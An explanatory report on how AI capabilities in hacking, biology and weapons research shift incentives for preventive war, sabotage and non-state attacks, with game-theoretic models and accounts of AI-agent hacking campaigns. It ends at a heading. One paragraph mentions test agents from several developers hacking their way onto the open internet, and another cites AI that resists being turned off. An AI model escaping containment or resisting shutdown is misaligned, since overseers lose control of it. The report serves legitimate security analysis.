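# How AI Capabilities in Cyber Operations, Biology and Weapons Research Change What States Have Reason to Do

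## Two kinds of danger: rival states and non-state actors

Artificial intelligence (AI) can make some harmful activities cheaper or more effective, including breaking into computer systems, working with dangerous organisms and designing weapons. The main danger may come from governments that fear each other or from groups that no government controls. A government that sees a rival gain a new means of attack may arm hastily, or attack while it still can. A non-state actor (a terrorist group, criminal gang, company or individual not acting for a government) may become able to do damage that once required a state's resources. Which danger is greater matters for policy because hotlines, treaties and threats of retaliation depend on having a government to deal with, whereas the usual remedy against a hidden group is to keep it from getting the capability.

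Analysts use "uplift" to mean the extra ability to do harm that a person or group gains from AI, compared with the tools they already had. Uplift depends on the user as much as on the AI. A model that turns an amateur into a competent intruder may do little more than speed up the work of an intelligence service with thousands of trained hackers. But a tool for designing proteins may be very useful to a state laboratory and useless to a person without one.

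Much of the writing on the subject concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work, but some of the arguments apply before AGI exists. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, deliberately uses the term for everything from existing language models to machines far beyond human ability.

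### Why a state might strike first

*Striking First*, a 2006 study by Mueller, Castillo, Morgan and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes preemptive attacks from preventive ones, which politicians often treat as the same. A state attacks preemptively to forestall an enemy attack that it believes is imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger, because it would rather fight now than later. Israel's raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak in 1981 was preventive, and so was the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, although the US government at the time called both kinds of attack "preemption". International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one.

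Preemptive and preventive attacks are both rare. *Striking First* explains the decision to attack by two judgements: how certain leaders are that the enemy will otherwise attack, and how much better off they expect to be if they strike first. In October 1973, Israel did not launch a preemptive attack on Egypt because the political harm outweighed a considerable military advantage. American leaders considered preventive war while the Soviet Union was first developing nuclear weapons, but they turned to deterrence because the threat was uncertain and an attack offered little more than the alternatives.

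Arguments about AI mostly concern preventive attack, because they concern a rival that is expected to grow stronger. They rest on what theorists of war call a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Its leaders may be sincere, but they cannot bind their successors, and no court can enforce the promise. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) argues that a state without AGI would have no credible guarantee that states with AGI would respect its core interests, or even its physical integrity, and might therefore act while the gap was still small.

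The opposite condition is strategic stability, in which no major power sees an advantage in striking first or in rushing to arm. Between nuclear powers it depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A country whose missile submarines would survive a surprise attack has no need to fire early in a crisis, and its enemy has little to gain from surprise. A new technology can upset this stability if it puts the submarines at risk, or if leaders merely believe that it will. Karl Mueller, lead author of *Striking First*, argues in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues that the pace of progress towards AGI matters less to deterrence than what decision-makers believe and expect about it.

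A preventive attack need not look like a war. Mueller's list of possible means includes missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassination and sabotage, which means deliberately damaging or disrupting a rival's systems. Spies and saboteurs may start with the same break-in to a computer network, but spies need the rival's laboratory to keep working so that there is something to steal. Mueller gives the example of Chinese leaders who might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, then copy the results and apply them faster. Espionage would be a priority under that plan, and sabotage would defeat its purpose. Evidence that states hack each other's research is therefore weak evidence that they intend to sabotage it.

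### Threats against governments and against hidden groups

Deterring an attack means persuading the attacker that it is not worth making. In Schaub's (2009) account, the adversary compares the value it expects from defiance with the value it expects from compliance, and the threat succeeds if defiance comes out worse. Deterrence by punishment makes defiance less attractive by threatening retaliation. Deterrence by denial lowers the expected benefit by making the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance through hardened buildings, spare copies of important data or stocks of medicine. Mueller adds that denial also requires the attacker to lose something by trying, because an attacker who loses almost nothing has little reason to refrain even when the odds of success are tiny. This matters for AI because, as Mueller notes, some ways of attacking an AI project need only a very small investment.

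The threat of punishment works well against governments because a state has territory, cities, an economy and a ruling group that wants to stay in power, all in known locations. Nuclear weapons strengthen the threat because, as Fearon recalls from the strategist Thomas Schelling, they allow one country to destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. But punishment requires attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack and being able to show it. Missiles crossing a border leave little doubt about who fired them, but a cyberattack or a factory fire may be hard to attribute, so even between states the threat of retaliation is weaker against covert action than against open war.

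Deterrence can fail against a small hidden group because the victim may not know whom to punish, and the culprit may have little that the victim can reach. President George W. Bush said in a speech at West Point in June 2002 that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend" (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002). Later that year, his government adopted a doctrine of striking first based on this view.

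Bush overstated how hard it is to deter non-state actors. Criminal gangs want money and can recognise a bad risk. Companies have offices and bank accounts, so ordinary law can reach them. Even terrorist organisations have leaders who may want to stay alive, and some depend on a government for shelter, which their enemies can threaten. Scholars of terrorism have built several revised theories of deterrence on such facts. These theories do not apply well to a person or tiny cell that has no sponsor and does not care about surviving. Deterrence among the major powers has to work on only a handful of governments, but if a weapon were within everyone's reach, deterrence would have to work on everyone. Fearon observes that if AGI let individuals anywhere make and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

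### Where the comparison comes from

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five national security problems that AGI poses in February 2025. Mitre explained them a month later in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025).

1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on enemy networks so thorough that the enemy cannot hit back by the same means.
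2. Systemic shifts. AGI might alter the balance of power as armed forces adopt it at scale, for example by favouring those who search for targets over those who hide them. On the historical record, adopting a technology well has counted for more than inventing it.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor", explaining to untrained people the steps towards a dangerous weapon. Knowing how to build such a weapon is not the same as building it, Mitre says, but AI agents that carry out tasks themselves may lower that barrier as well.
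4. Artificial entities. An AGI might act independently in the world, outside human control, and resist attempts to turn it off.
5. Instability. The race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict, since nations may act on mistaken beliefs about how far a rival has got and what it intends.

Wonder weapons, systemic shifts and instability are chiefly problems between governments. The problem of nonexperts concerns people outside government, and that of artificial entities concerns the machines themselves. The same technology can, however, pose more than one kind of danger. Mitre uses hacking as an example of a wonder weapon and, in the form of virulent malware, as an example of what a malicious mentor might teach. Hacking therefore gives great powers reason to fear both each other and amateurs, and we cannot tell from the technology alone which danger is greater.

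In a June 2025 talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse. This could happen if a government restricted access to its best models to keep them from criminals, since rival states would also be shut out and might wonder what it was doing with them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the older distinction between punishable and unpunishable enemies to AI and proposes a different remedy for each. For rival states, it proposes deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. For terrorists and other rogue actors, it proposes nonproliferation, modeled on controls over fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons,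 which would include tracking the most advanced AI chips. The threat of sabotage is meant to dissuade superpowers from making such a bid, while nonproliferation limits what terrorists are able to do, whatever they intend.

Later work keeps the division. Negele and colleagues treat shifts of power between states separately from shifts to individuals, criminal groups or AI systems. Participants at an expert workshop of the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named the spread of weapons of mass destruction, destabilising military and cyber activity, and loss of control over AI as distinct risks. Governments now use the division too. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a joint protocol on best practices to keep "nonstate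 actors" from getting powerful models. Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent, in an interview during the summit, also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. The two countries had begun their dialogue on AI by late September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

### Three capabilities and two claims

Offensive cyber operations break into other people's computers to steal, spy or do damage. They depend on finding and exploiting software flaws, and AI has become good at both. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. In June it released a version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Such safeguards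 are much harder to maintain in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open-weight and that the US government has encouraged American open-weight models.

AI can help in biology in two ways. General-purpose chatbots can explain published science and help solve problems at the bench, which matters most to people with little training. Specialised design tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, serve medicine but could also help a skilled team make something more dangerous than anything found in nature. Either way, much physical work remains. Fearon suggests that large-scale manufacture and delivery have been an important obstacle for non-state actors, because they are difficult and comparatively easy to detect. An agent that spreads from person to person might make large-scale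 manufacture unnecessary.

Weapons research is the least visible of the three. AI might help scientists and engineers develop new sensors, missiles, defences or materials faster, shortening the time between an idea and a working weapon. Negele and colleagues describe the argument that automated research could produce new weapons faster than an enemy could adapt to them. They also note that weapons with such sudden and decisive effects have been rare, with the tank and stealth aircraft among the few candidates.

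AI that helps develop weapons differs from AI used inside them or in command. A drone that picks its own target, or a program that advises a commander, affects how forces fight and how quickly. In 2024, President Biden and President Xi said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement concerns AI used in fighting and command, and does not cover a model that helps engineers design a better missile. AI used in weapons research changes which weapons will exist in five years, and the expectation of those weapons gives a rival a motive for preventive attack.

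Two claims about these capabilities recur in the debate. The first is that offensive cyber capability encourages sabotage between major powers. Hacking seems to let a state set back a rival at low cost, without bombs and perhaps without being traced, and AI projects depend on large numbers of computers. Negele and colleagues list cyberattacks on data centres among the possible forms of preventive action against a rival's AGI project.

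The other is that the danger from AI help in biology comes mainly from non-state actors. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that fear of retaliation, arms control and the difficulty of protecting one's own population from an infection restrain governments but may not restrain a terrorist. Still, he is only "slightly less concerned" about states than about individuals, non-state groups and laboratory accidents.

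## A model of when a new capability makes attack pay

Whether a new capability makes an attack worthwhile depends on what the attacker expects to gain and lose. Three small models compare these gains and losses for open war against a rising rival, covert sabotage, and attacks by non-state actors. The numbers are invented to show how one quantity affects another and don't describe any real country.

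### Open war against a rising rival

War destroys wealth and lives, so some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon illustrates this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two parties who can either divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. A fight is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. One of Fearon's explanations for why rational governments might still miss such a split is the commitment problem, in which a declining state cannot hold its rival to today's split once the rival is stronger.

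Suppose that two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, such as territory or influence over trade. One of them is losing ground and has to choose between attacking now and living with the other's rise. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- δ (delta) is the value it puts on next year's benefits as a share of this year's. A patient state has a δ close to 1.
- V = 1/(1 − δ) is the value today of holding the whole benefit for ever.
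- p1 is its chance of winning a war now.
- p2 is its chance of winning from next year on, once the rival has grown stronger.
- c is the cost of a war to the declining state, in the same units as the benefit.

The declining state attacks if

p1·V − c > 1 + δ(p2·V − c)

The left-hand side is what a war now is worth to the declining state, since the winner takes everything forever. The right-hand side is the most it can get from peace. This year the rival can concede the entire benefit, worth 1. From next year on, the rival will concede only enough to stop the declining state from fighting, so the declining state gets the value of a war at that point, p2·V − c, multiplied by δ because it comes a year later. The inequality is Fearon's condition for preventive war, rewritten from the declining state's side.

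If δ = 0.9, then V = 10. With p1 = 0.6 and c = 1, war now is worth 6 − 1 = 5. If p2 falls to 0.3, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.8, so the state attacks. If p2 falls only to 0.55, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5.5 − 1) = 5.05, slightly more than war, so the state stays at peace.

The declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq great bargaining power over a country that relied on that oil. A government could similarly fear the bargaining power that AI would give a rival, even if it didn't expect to be conquered.

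The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 came in ten equal yearly steps, the declining state would never attack. In the first year p2 would be 0.57, peace would be worth up to 5.23 against 5 for war, and the margin would widen after that. A sudden change gives the rival no time to keep the peace with yearly concessions. The political scientist Jack Levy gives the example of Japan, which went to war with Russia in 1904 partly because a single project, the Trans-Siberian railway, would on completion let Russia bring far more power to bear in East Asia.

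Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war, including preemptive war, to large, rapid shifts of power. A state that negotiates when it could strike first gives its enemy the advantage of surprise, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Powell also measures the damage from war differently, as the share f of the disputed benefits that fighting destroys. Let Δ be the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. If both states are very patient, and the declining state makes the offers and so keeps whatever peace saves, it attacks when Δ(1 − f) > f. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys a third, the fall must exceed 50 points. If war destroys half or more, no shift of power can give the state reason to attack, because the fall would have to exceed 100 points.

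Nuclear retaliation is the obvious way for a war to become that destructive. Suppose c in the first formula rises to 6, made up of ordinary costs of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation costing 50. War now is worth 6 − 6 = 0. War next year, with p2 at 0.3, would be worth −3, but the declining state can choose peace instead, which at worst gives it none of the benefit and so is worth 0. Peace is therefore worth the 1 that the state can get this year, and it does not attack, although its power falls as steeply as before. This result depends on what leaders believe about retaliation. If they put the chance at one in fifty, c drops to 2, war now is worth 4 and peace is worth 1.9, so they attack. A technology that persuaded leaders they could escape retaliation would therefore make war more likely even if it didn't change their odds of victory.

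Beliefs about the stakes have a similar effect, because Fearon's c measures the cost of war relative to what the winner gains. A government convinced that AI will determine who dominates the century will tolerate more destruction than one that sees AI as an important industry.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts this family of models to AI and lists doubts that weaken the case for attack. A rival of the United States may be unsure that AI can deliver decisive superiority, that the United States is about to obtain it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The formula shows roughly how much such doubts matter. Suppose that p2 may either fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.6. If war costs 1, the declining state attacks once it puts the chance of a fall at just under 20 per cent. If war costs 4, that chance must exceed 44 per cent, so doubt restrains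 a state much more when war is costly.

A rising state's promise of restraint will reassure its rival only if the rival expects the promise to hold after the rise. In one of Patell and Guest's games, a state makes this promise before it has superiority and incurs a penalty if it later breaks it. The promise is credible only if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from dominance, and a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. Spending money in advance doesn't show that a government is restrained, because an aggressive one has at least as much reason to pay for protection from an early attack. Fearon points to a different remedy, in which the rising state gives away or limits the sources of its new strength. For example, European powers once expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating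 gains.

People who share this logic disagree about how likely competition over AI is to cause war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's article and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of war to be low, but they think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That fits the formula, since a state that already held a monopoly might be likely to win with few losses, while a state trying to prevent one would be acting on a forecast that a rival would gain it.

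Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and the two leading AI countries both have nuclear weapons. The first reason has weakened now that Washington and Beijing discuss AI at the highest level. The nuclear reason remains strong but not conclusive, since, as Rendall and colleagues note, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk again if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself at explosive speed. In the formula, this means that p2 falls sharply and no one doubts that it has.

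### Covert sabotage

A state that would lose too much in a war can still try to slow its rival down. Kenkel and Schram (2023) list sanctions, help for an adversary's enemies, cyberattacks and drone strikes among the many options between peace and war. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) calls limited attacks that slow a rival's rise "hassling", and compares them to a steam valve because they can relieve the pressure for preventive war with smaller losses than a war would bring. In 2007, for example, Israel disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was building.

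For a state considering such an operation, sabotage pays if

s·d·L > q·R + k

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is the chance that the operation succeeds.
- d is the share of the feared loss that the resulting delay prevents. It is 1 if the delay removes the threat altogether.
- L is the loss that the state fears if the rival's project goes ahead undisturbed.
- q is the chance that the victim correctly works out who did it.
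- R is the cost of the retaliation that follows.
- k is the cost of the operation itself, including any secret tools that it uses up.

Let L = 100 and R = 60 throughout.

| Operation | s | d | q | k | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude tools | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 35 | No |
| Better tools | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 40 | 19 | Yes |
| Better tools, brief delay | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 19 | No |

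In this example, better tools double the saboteur's chance of success, make the culprit harder to identify and cut the cost of the operation. Even so, sabotage is worthwhile only if the delay prevents more than 47.5 per cent of the feared loss, which it will not do if the rival soon recovers. Repeating a brief disruption does not help as long as each attempt carries the same risks and costs, because the saboteur should expect to lose from each one. A delay is worth most to a saboteur who can use the time, for instance to catch up or to negotiate a limit on both countries' projects.

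The term q·R reflects the standard point in deterrence that an attacker who may escape blame discounts the punishment. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) also distinguishes three mistakes a victim can make: missing an attack, perceiving one that never happened, and blaming the wrong party. The Stuxnet worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site malfunction for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage from within. In 1998, American investigators traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, attributed them to Iraq and sent a strike team, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

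The value of q also depends on how states behave, not only on the technology. Baliga and colleagues show that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects that attacker more and everyone else less, which encourages everyone else to attack. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics, hiding behind a country with a record of hacking. Better detection can weaken deterrence if it mostly turns up attacks that are hard to attribute. A government may also weaken deterrence by demanding too much certainty before it retaliates.

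The target's behaviour can change too. Schram argues that a state known to be good at limited attacks may embolden its rival, because the rival comes to expect a raid rather than an invasion. After Iraq refused to admit weapons inspectors in 1998, the United States bombed it for four days. On Schram's reading, Saddam Hussein concluded that further defiance would probably bring another limited bombing campaign, and took risks that ended in the invasion of 2003. That is one interpretation of one leader's thinking, but the general point applies to the inequality. A fall in k or a rise in s may lead the rival to build faster or take greater risks, which raises L.

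The retaliation cost R also has to include escalation. Levy notes that a limited preventive strike can grow into all-out war if the target responds with force, and that the attacker presumably takes this into account. Suppose an operation with the better tools has a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting a war that would cost 2,500. That adds 25 to the expected cost, bringing it to 44. The gain is only 40, so the operation is no longer worthwhile. The inequality describes a single decision by one government, whereas *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions.

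### Attacks by non-state actors

For attackers outside government, counting people makes more sense than weighing one decision-maker's gains and losses. Let W be the number of people willing to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and let a be the share of them who are able to. The number of people both willing and able is W × a.

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack (W = 1,000). If one in 1,000 of them is able, there is one capable attacker. If AI raises that share to one in 100, there are ten, even though nobody has become more hostile. If each capable attacker independently has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 5 per cent to about 40 per cent.

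Threats of retaliation have little effect in this model because they can change only *W*. To cancel a tenfold rise in *a*, they would have to dissuade 900 of the 1,000 willing attackers, some of whom may expect to die in the attack anyway. Denial can affect more of the model. Controls on materials and safeguards on AI models limit *a*, and better defences reduce the chance that a capable attacker succeeds.

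Both W and a are very hard to estimate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon remarks that more than one person in eight billion would release a deadly pathogen if they could, which is a claim about W alone. Predictions about a have a poor record. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as one of the field's "myths" the idea that do-it-yourself biology would supply terrorists with the knowledge and tools they need. It quotes a 2008 article that imagined practically anyone of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. That record does not show that a will stay low as AI improves, but it is a reason to ask what willing people can actually do with a new tool. Estimates of the risk of bioterrorism depend largely on the answer.

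The same arithmetic shows why uplift depends so much on the user. A government with an established weapons laboratory is already able to attack, so teaching it the basics doesn't add an attacker.

### Misperception, domestic politics and accidents

The formula for preventive war assumes that both states know the odds. In practice leaders act on estimates, which can be wrong in ways that diplomacy does not correct. In Fearon's example of the $100, if each side is certain of victory, each values a fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Similarly, in 1904 Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not talk the Russians out of their confidence, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and revealing the war plan would have spoiled it. The war thus had an informational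 cause as well as the preventive motive that Levy describes.

AI is likely to make such errors more common. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capabilities are hard to measure, unlike planes and missiles, which can be counted, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. In the model, even a modest error can change whether leaders choose war. If they believe that p2 will be 0.3 when it will be 0.55, they start a war worth 5 and give up a peace worth up to 5.05.

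Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer war to a settlement that would be better for the country, if winning would help the faction stay in power. Powell also describes another motive that the formula omits, the expense of deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If keeping up in an AI race required very heavy spending every year, some leaders might come to see an early fight as cheaper, even without a sudden shift of power.

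Accidents can start a nuclear war that no government has chosen. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models conventional fighting that may inadvertently escalate into a nuclear exchange, with a risk that depends partly on how long the fighting lasts. Because of chance, all of these models can show which changes raise the pressure to attack, but none can forecast a particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

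### Properties that decide who gains a reason to attack

Seven properties of a capability determine most of the quantities in the models. The same property often affects governments and non-state actors differently.

| Property | Rival states | Non-state actors |
|---|---|---|
| Materials needed | States can usually obtain them, but a large plant gives a saboteur a target and so raises s. | Scarce materials keep a low, whatever AI can teach. |
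| Who already has the capability | If both rivals have it, AI may change p2 very little. | If only states have it, AI has more room to raise a. |
| Control over effects | Harm that spreads back to the attacker adds to c or k. | An attacker who does not care who suffers is not deterred by the spread. |
| Attribution | A low q makes sabotage more attractive. | It matters only to attackers who fear punishment. |
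| Permanence of damage | Quick repairs lower d and can make sabotage pointless. | One brief disruption may be enough to frighten people or extort money. |
| Ease of defence | Good defences lower s and limit the fall from p1 to p2. | Good defences reduce the chance that a capable attacker succeeds. |
| Speed of the power shift | A sudden fall from p1 to p2 strengthens the case for preventive war. | A rapid rise in a leaves defenders less time to prepare. |

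A state's incentive to attack depends on these properties in combination. A state has little reason to sabotage a rival that can repair the damage in a week, even if the attack is hard to trace. A rival's new weapon may not justify a war, even if it arrives suddenly, when the rival's nuclear forces would survive the attack.

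## What AI adds to offensive cyber operations

A hacking operation usually has five stages. The attackers pick targets and map their systems, find a weakness, get in, move through the network to the machines or accounts they want, and cause an effect, such as copying files, locking them for ransom or stopping a pump. AI now reduces the labour needed at every stage and the expertise needed at several. It helps least with damaging one particular facility or staying hidden for years, which governments have the most practice at doing.

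Attackers at first used AI mainly as an assistant. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 AI made them more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. During 2026 many moved on to what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls "agentic offensive frameworks", in which several AI agents divide up the work, run hacking tools, read the results and choose what to try next. Developers first made these frameworks for "red teams", specialists who attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. The framework that has attracted the most attention is Artex.

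### Chinese state-linked campaigns

The campaign with the most published detail is by Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group that the American security company CrowdStrike first identified in 2021. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group combined Artex with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second, commercial model. According to Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October 2026. The targets included foreign ministries, the presidency of a European country, telephone companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and pharmaceuticals.

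Published counts of the victims differ widely. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had confirmed a break-in, or had moderate confidence in one, at about 70 per cent of the targets, or roughly 140. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives nine, counting only the organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to do something inside the network. Both figures can be correct because they describe different stages of the attack. The larger one is not a count of stolen secrets, though a foothold may be valuable later even if nobody uses it now.

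The gain in speed is clearer. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told Kapko that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, whereas Artex could exceed 1,500. This does not mean proportionally more successes, since an agent can try many things that fail. In one intrusion the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

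The Hacker News reports that a human operator still oversaw the agents, stepped in to steer them, and in one case gave them digital keys that the victim had not changed since 2022. In CrowdStrike's reading, the tool let a small team pursue more targets than it could have handled by hand, but the group's mission was still to gain access for spying.

An intrusion in Taiwan a few months earlier depended less on human direction. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) summarises the findings of the Israeli security firm Dream, which called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. The attackers built their tool from two freely available agent frameworks. Over four days in early July, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The evidence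 that agents did most of the work is stronger than the evidence about who directed them. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had been behind an intrusion into government agencies, but named no culprit and reported no disruption. Dream could not tell which AI model the attackers had used.

Lee writes that TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hacking groups, found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they handed target scouting and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. The company's chief analyst described DeepSeek as fairly powerful and said its safeguards against hacking were very weak.

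AI agents can interpret what a scan of the internet turns up and act on it, work that used to need a trained person for each target. Scanning for openings already took little effort, and China was already hacking on an industrial scale. Taiwan's security bureau counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024. A group of Chinese contractors, whose employer's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces, ran a large scanning platform from 2018 until June 2026, two months before the US Justice Department seized its internet domains. Human engineers had built that platform well before hackers had AI agents. Even if agents double the number of attacks, the damage may not double.

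CrowdStrike, Dream and TeamT5 sell protection against hackers, so they have a commercial reason to make attackers look formidable. But government agencies have also seen the same tools in use. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission's systems in October. Microsoft has linked a separate set of Artex attacks to another Chinese group.

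### Which stages have become easier

AI mostly saves attackers labour in choosing and mapping targets. Vapor Panda knew how to research a foreign ministry before it had Artex, but its staff could work on only a limited number at once. The agents largely removed that limit, so the group could attack 200 organisations without hiring a hacker for each one.

AI saves an attacker labour or skill in finding a weakness, depending on the kind of weakness. Most intrusions rely on known weaknesses, such as software that nobody has updated or a password that nobody has changed. Finding these takes more patience than skill, and AI agents search exhaustively without tiring. The NCSC notes that agents can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

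Finding a previously unknown flaw and working out how to exploit it used to take rare expertise. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* reports that in the spring of 2026, Google for the first time caught a criminal group exploiting such a flaw with code that Google believes AI helped to write. Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public, had also found such flaws.

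AI agents can also carry out the break-in. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a framework turned software flaws into working attacks on its own during real intrusions. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) describes another case that Google investigated, in which hackers linked to China took about 15 minutes to get deep into a victim's systems. Meyers, who tried the tool Artex, told Sabin that it did what a human tester would do, but at a speed and scale no human could match. He added that such tools still need a weakness to exploit.

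Tests of the newest models have also revealed offensive capabilities, sometimes by accident. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) refers to a series of incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers hacked their way onto the open internet. In December the NCSC published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A model that can break into a company during a test could probably do the same for a criminal who obtained it and removed its safeguards.

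Some attackers get into systems without exploiting any flaw. North Korean operatives use AI to help create false identities and then take remote jobs at technology companies. CrowdStrike attributes to one such group 47 per cent of state-sponsored intrusions against the technology sector in which a person worked directly in the victim's systems. AI reduces the non-technical skill these operatives need to pass for somebody else in a foreign language.

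Once inside a network, attackers have to work out where they are, collect more passwords and reach the machines they are targeting. Agents did this in both the Taiwanese and the Vapor Panda cases. Google also describes malware called PromptSpy, which uses a model to interpret the state of an infected system and generate the next commands. At this stage, current agents try one thing after another, which a defender watching the network can easily notice. The NCSC warns that this may change if developers of future frameworks prioritize stealth.

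The final stage varies most in difficulty. Copying a personnel file or locking a company's records is easy for someone who already controls the system. Causing physical damage is much harder, because the attacker must understand the equipment and defeat whatever keeps it safe when the computers fail. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, makes this point in the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled flights on a huge scale, but backup communications and manual flying helped every plane in the air land safely. Martin argues that in most sectors hackers can cause mayhem but not mass casualties. Healthcare is the main exception, and he cites a University of Minnesota estimate that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016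 to 2021.

AI can help an attacker understand industrial equipment, but it cannot remove safeguards such as a manual valve or a pilot. Disruptive attacks also do not always need AI. Sabin found no clear evidence that hackers used it when they tampered with refrigeration at dozens of European supermarkets in the autumn of 2026.

### What criminals gain

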